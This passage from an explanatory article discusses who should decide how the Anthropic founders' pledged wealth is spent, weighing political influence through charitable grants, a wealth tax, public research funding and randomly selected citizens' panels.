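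Stock also reports that a former employee recalled being asked, in a job interview at Anthropic, whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer. If that experience was common, some early employees may have pledged partly to fit in.

The public has more reason to worry if gifts buy political help. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2020) found that the charitable foundations of large American companies gave more to charities in a congressional district when its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. They estimated that about 6% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated. In a second study (2021), they found that non-profits were more likely to comment on a proposed federal rule if a company that had recently given them money also commented, and that the two comments tended to be similar.

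Neither study was about AI companies. But even with the Public Benefit Fund's ban on political giving, a charity hoping for a second grant could support Anthropic's position, or keep quiet when it disagrees. The fund could reduce this pressure by making grants that last many years and letting people outside the company choose the recipients.

### Taxes, public research and citizens' panels

Higher taxes would move the decision from donors to elected governments. Amodei supports them, and argued in his January essay that extreme inequality would justify them. He also warned other billionaires that if they opposed a well-designed tax, they would end up with a badly designed one.

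If Congress taxed the Anthropic founders' shares, worth $193 billion together, at 2% a year, it would raise about $3.9 billion in the first year. That is more than the $2.9 billion the founders would give at the usual rate for rich people, but far less than the $15.5 billion they would give if they paid out 10% of their pledge. The government would also receive the money whether or not the founders changed their minds about giving.

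Little of this revenue would likely go to preventing extinction. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $3.9 billion would cover roughly five hours of its spending. People who object to private power may accept this, because voters could ask for more spending on existential risk if they wanted it, but those who think elections neglect future people will see it as the main drawback.

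Public research funding would deal with that problem more directly. Britain set up its AI institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. In the United States, Open Philanthropy helped fund a $20 million programme on safe AI systems, but the National Science Foundation, a public agency, ran the competition. Other donors could copy this arrangement if they care more about the research than about choosing who does it.

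But governments can change course suddenly. In 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the American AI Safety Institute. A field that relied entirely on public money could lose most of its staff after one election. Private donors are useful as a second source of funding even when a government is already active, particularly for research that might embarrass that government.

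In 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress, let a **citizens' panel** of 50 people decide how to give away €25 million of her inheritance. The organisers invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents of Austria and picked a group that resembled the population. The members met over six weekends, heard from experts and divided the money among 77 organisations, many of which work on poverty, housing or the environment. Each member received €1,200 per weekend. These payments totalled about €360,000, or 1.4% of the amount the panel gave away.

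A panel like this would struggle to compare two proposals for alignment research, but it could decide how to divide money between present and future people, or between making AI safer and slowing its development, and leave the choice of projects to specialists. NICE, the body that recommends which treatments Britain's health service should pay for, used to consult a similar panel, a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. In 2003 the council advised that health should not count for more at some ages than at others, which directly answers the question in Amodei's blog post.

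Panels have weaknesses too. Whoever chooses the experts can steer the discussion, and 50 Austrians or Americans cannot represent everyone whom extinction would affect. Even a group drawn from many countries, like the 100-person Global Assembly on climate change in 2021, would be a tiny sample of humanity. A panel might also overlook a danger few people have heard of. In 2015 an ordinary panel would probably have spent little or nothing on AI safety, and people who now think the early grants were valuable would consider that a serious mistake.

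Private donors have their best claim to decide which risks society works on when a risk is obscure and the sums are small, but AI is no longer obscure and the sums are very large. If the Public Benefit Fund paid out 5% of its value a year at December prices, a citizens' panel could divide nearly $5 billion among causes in the first year.
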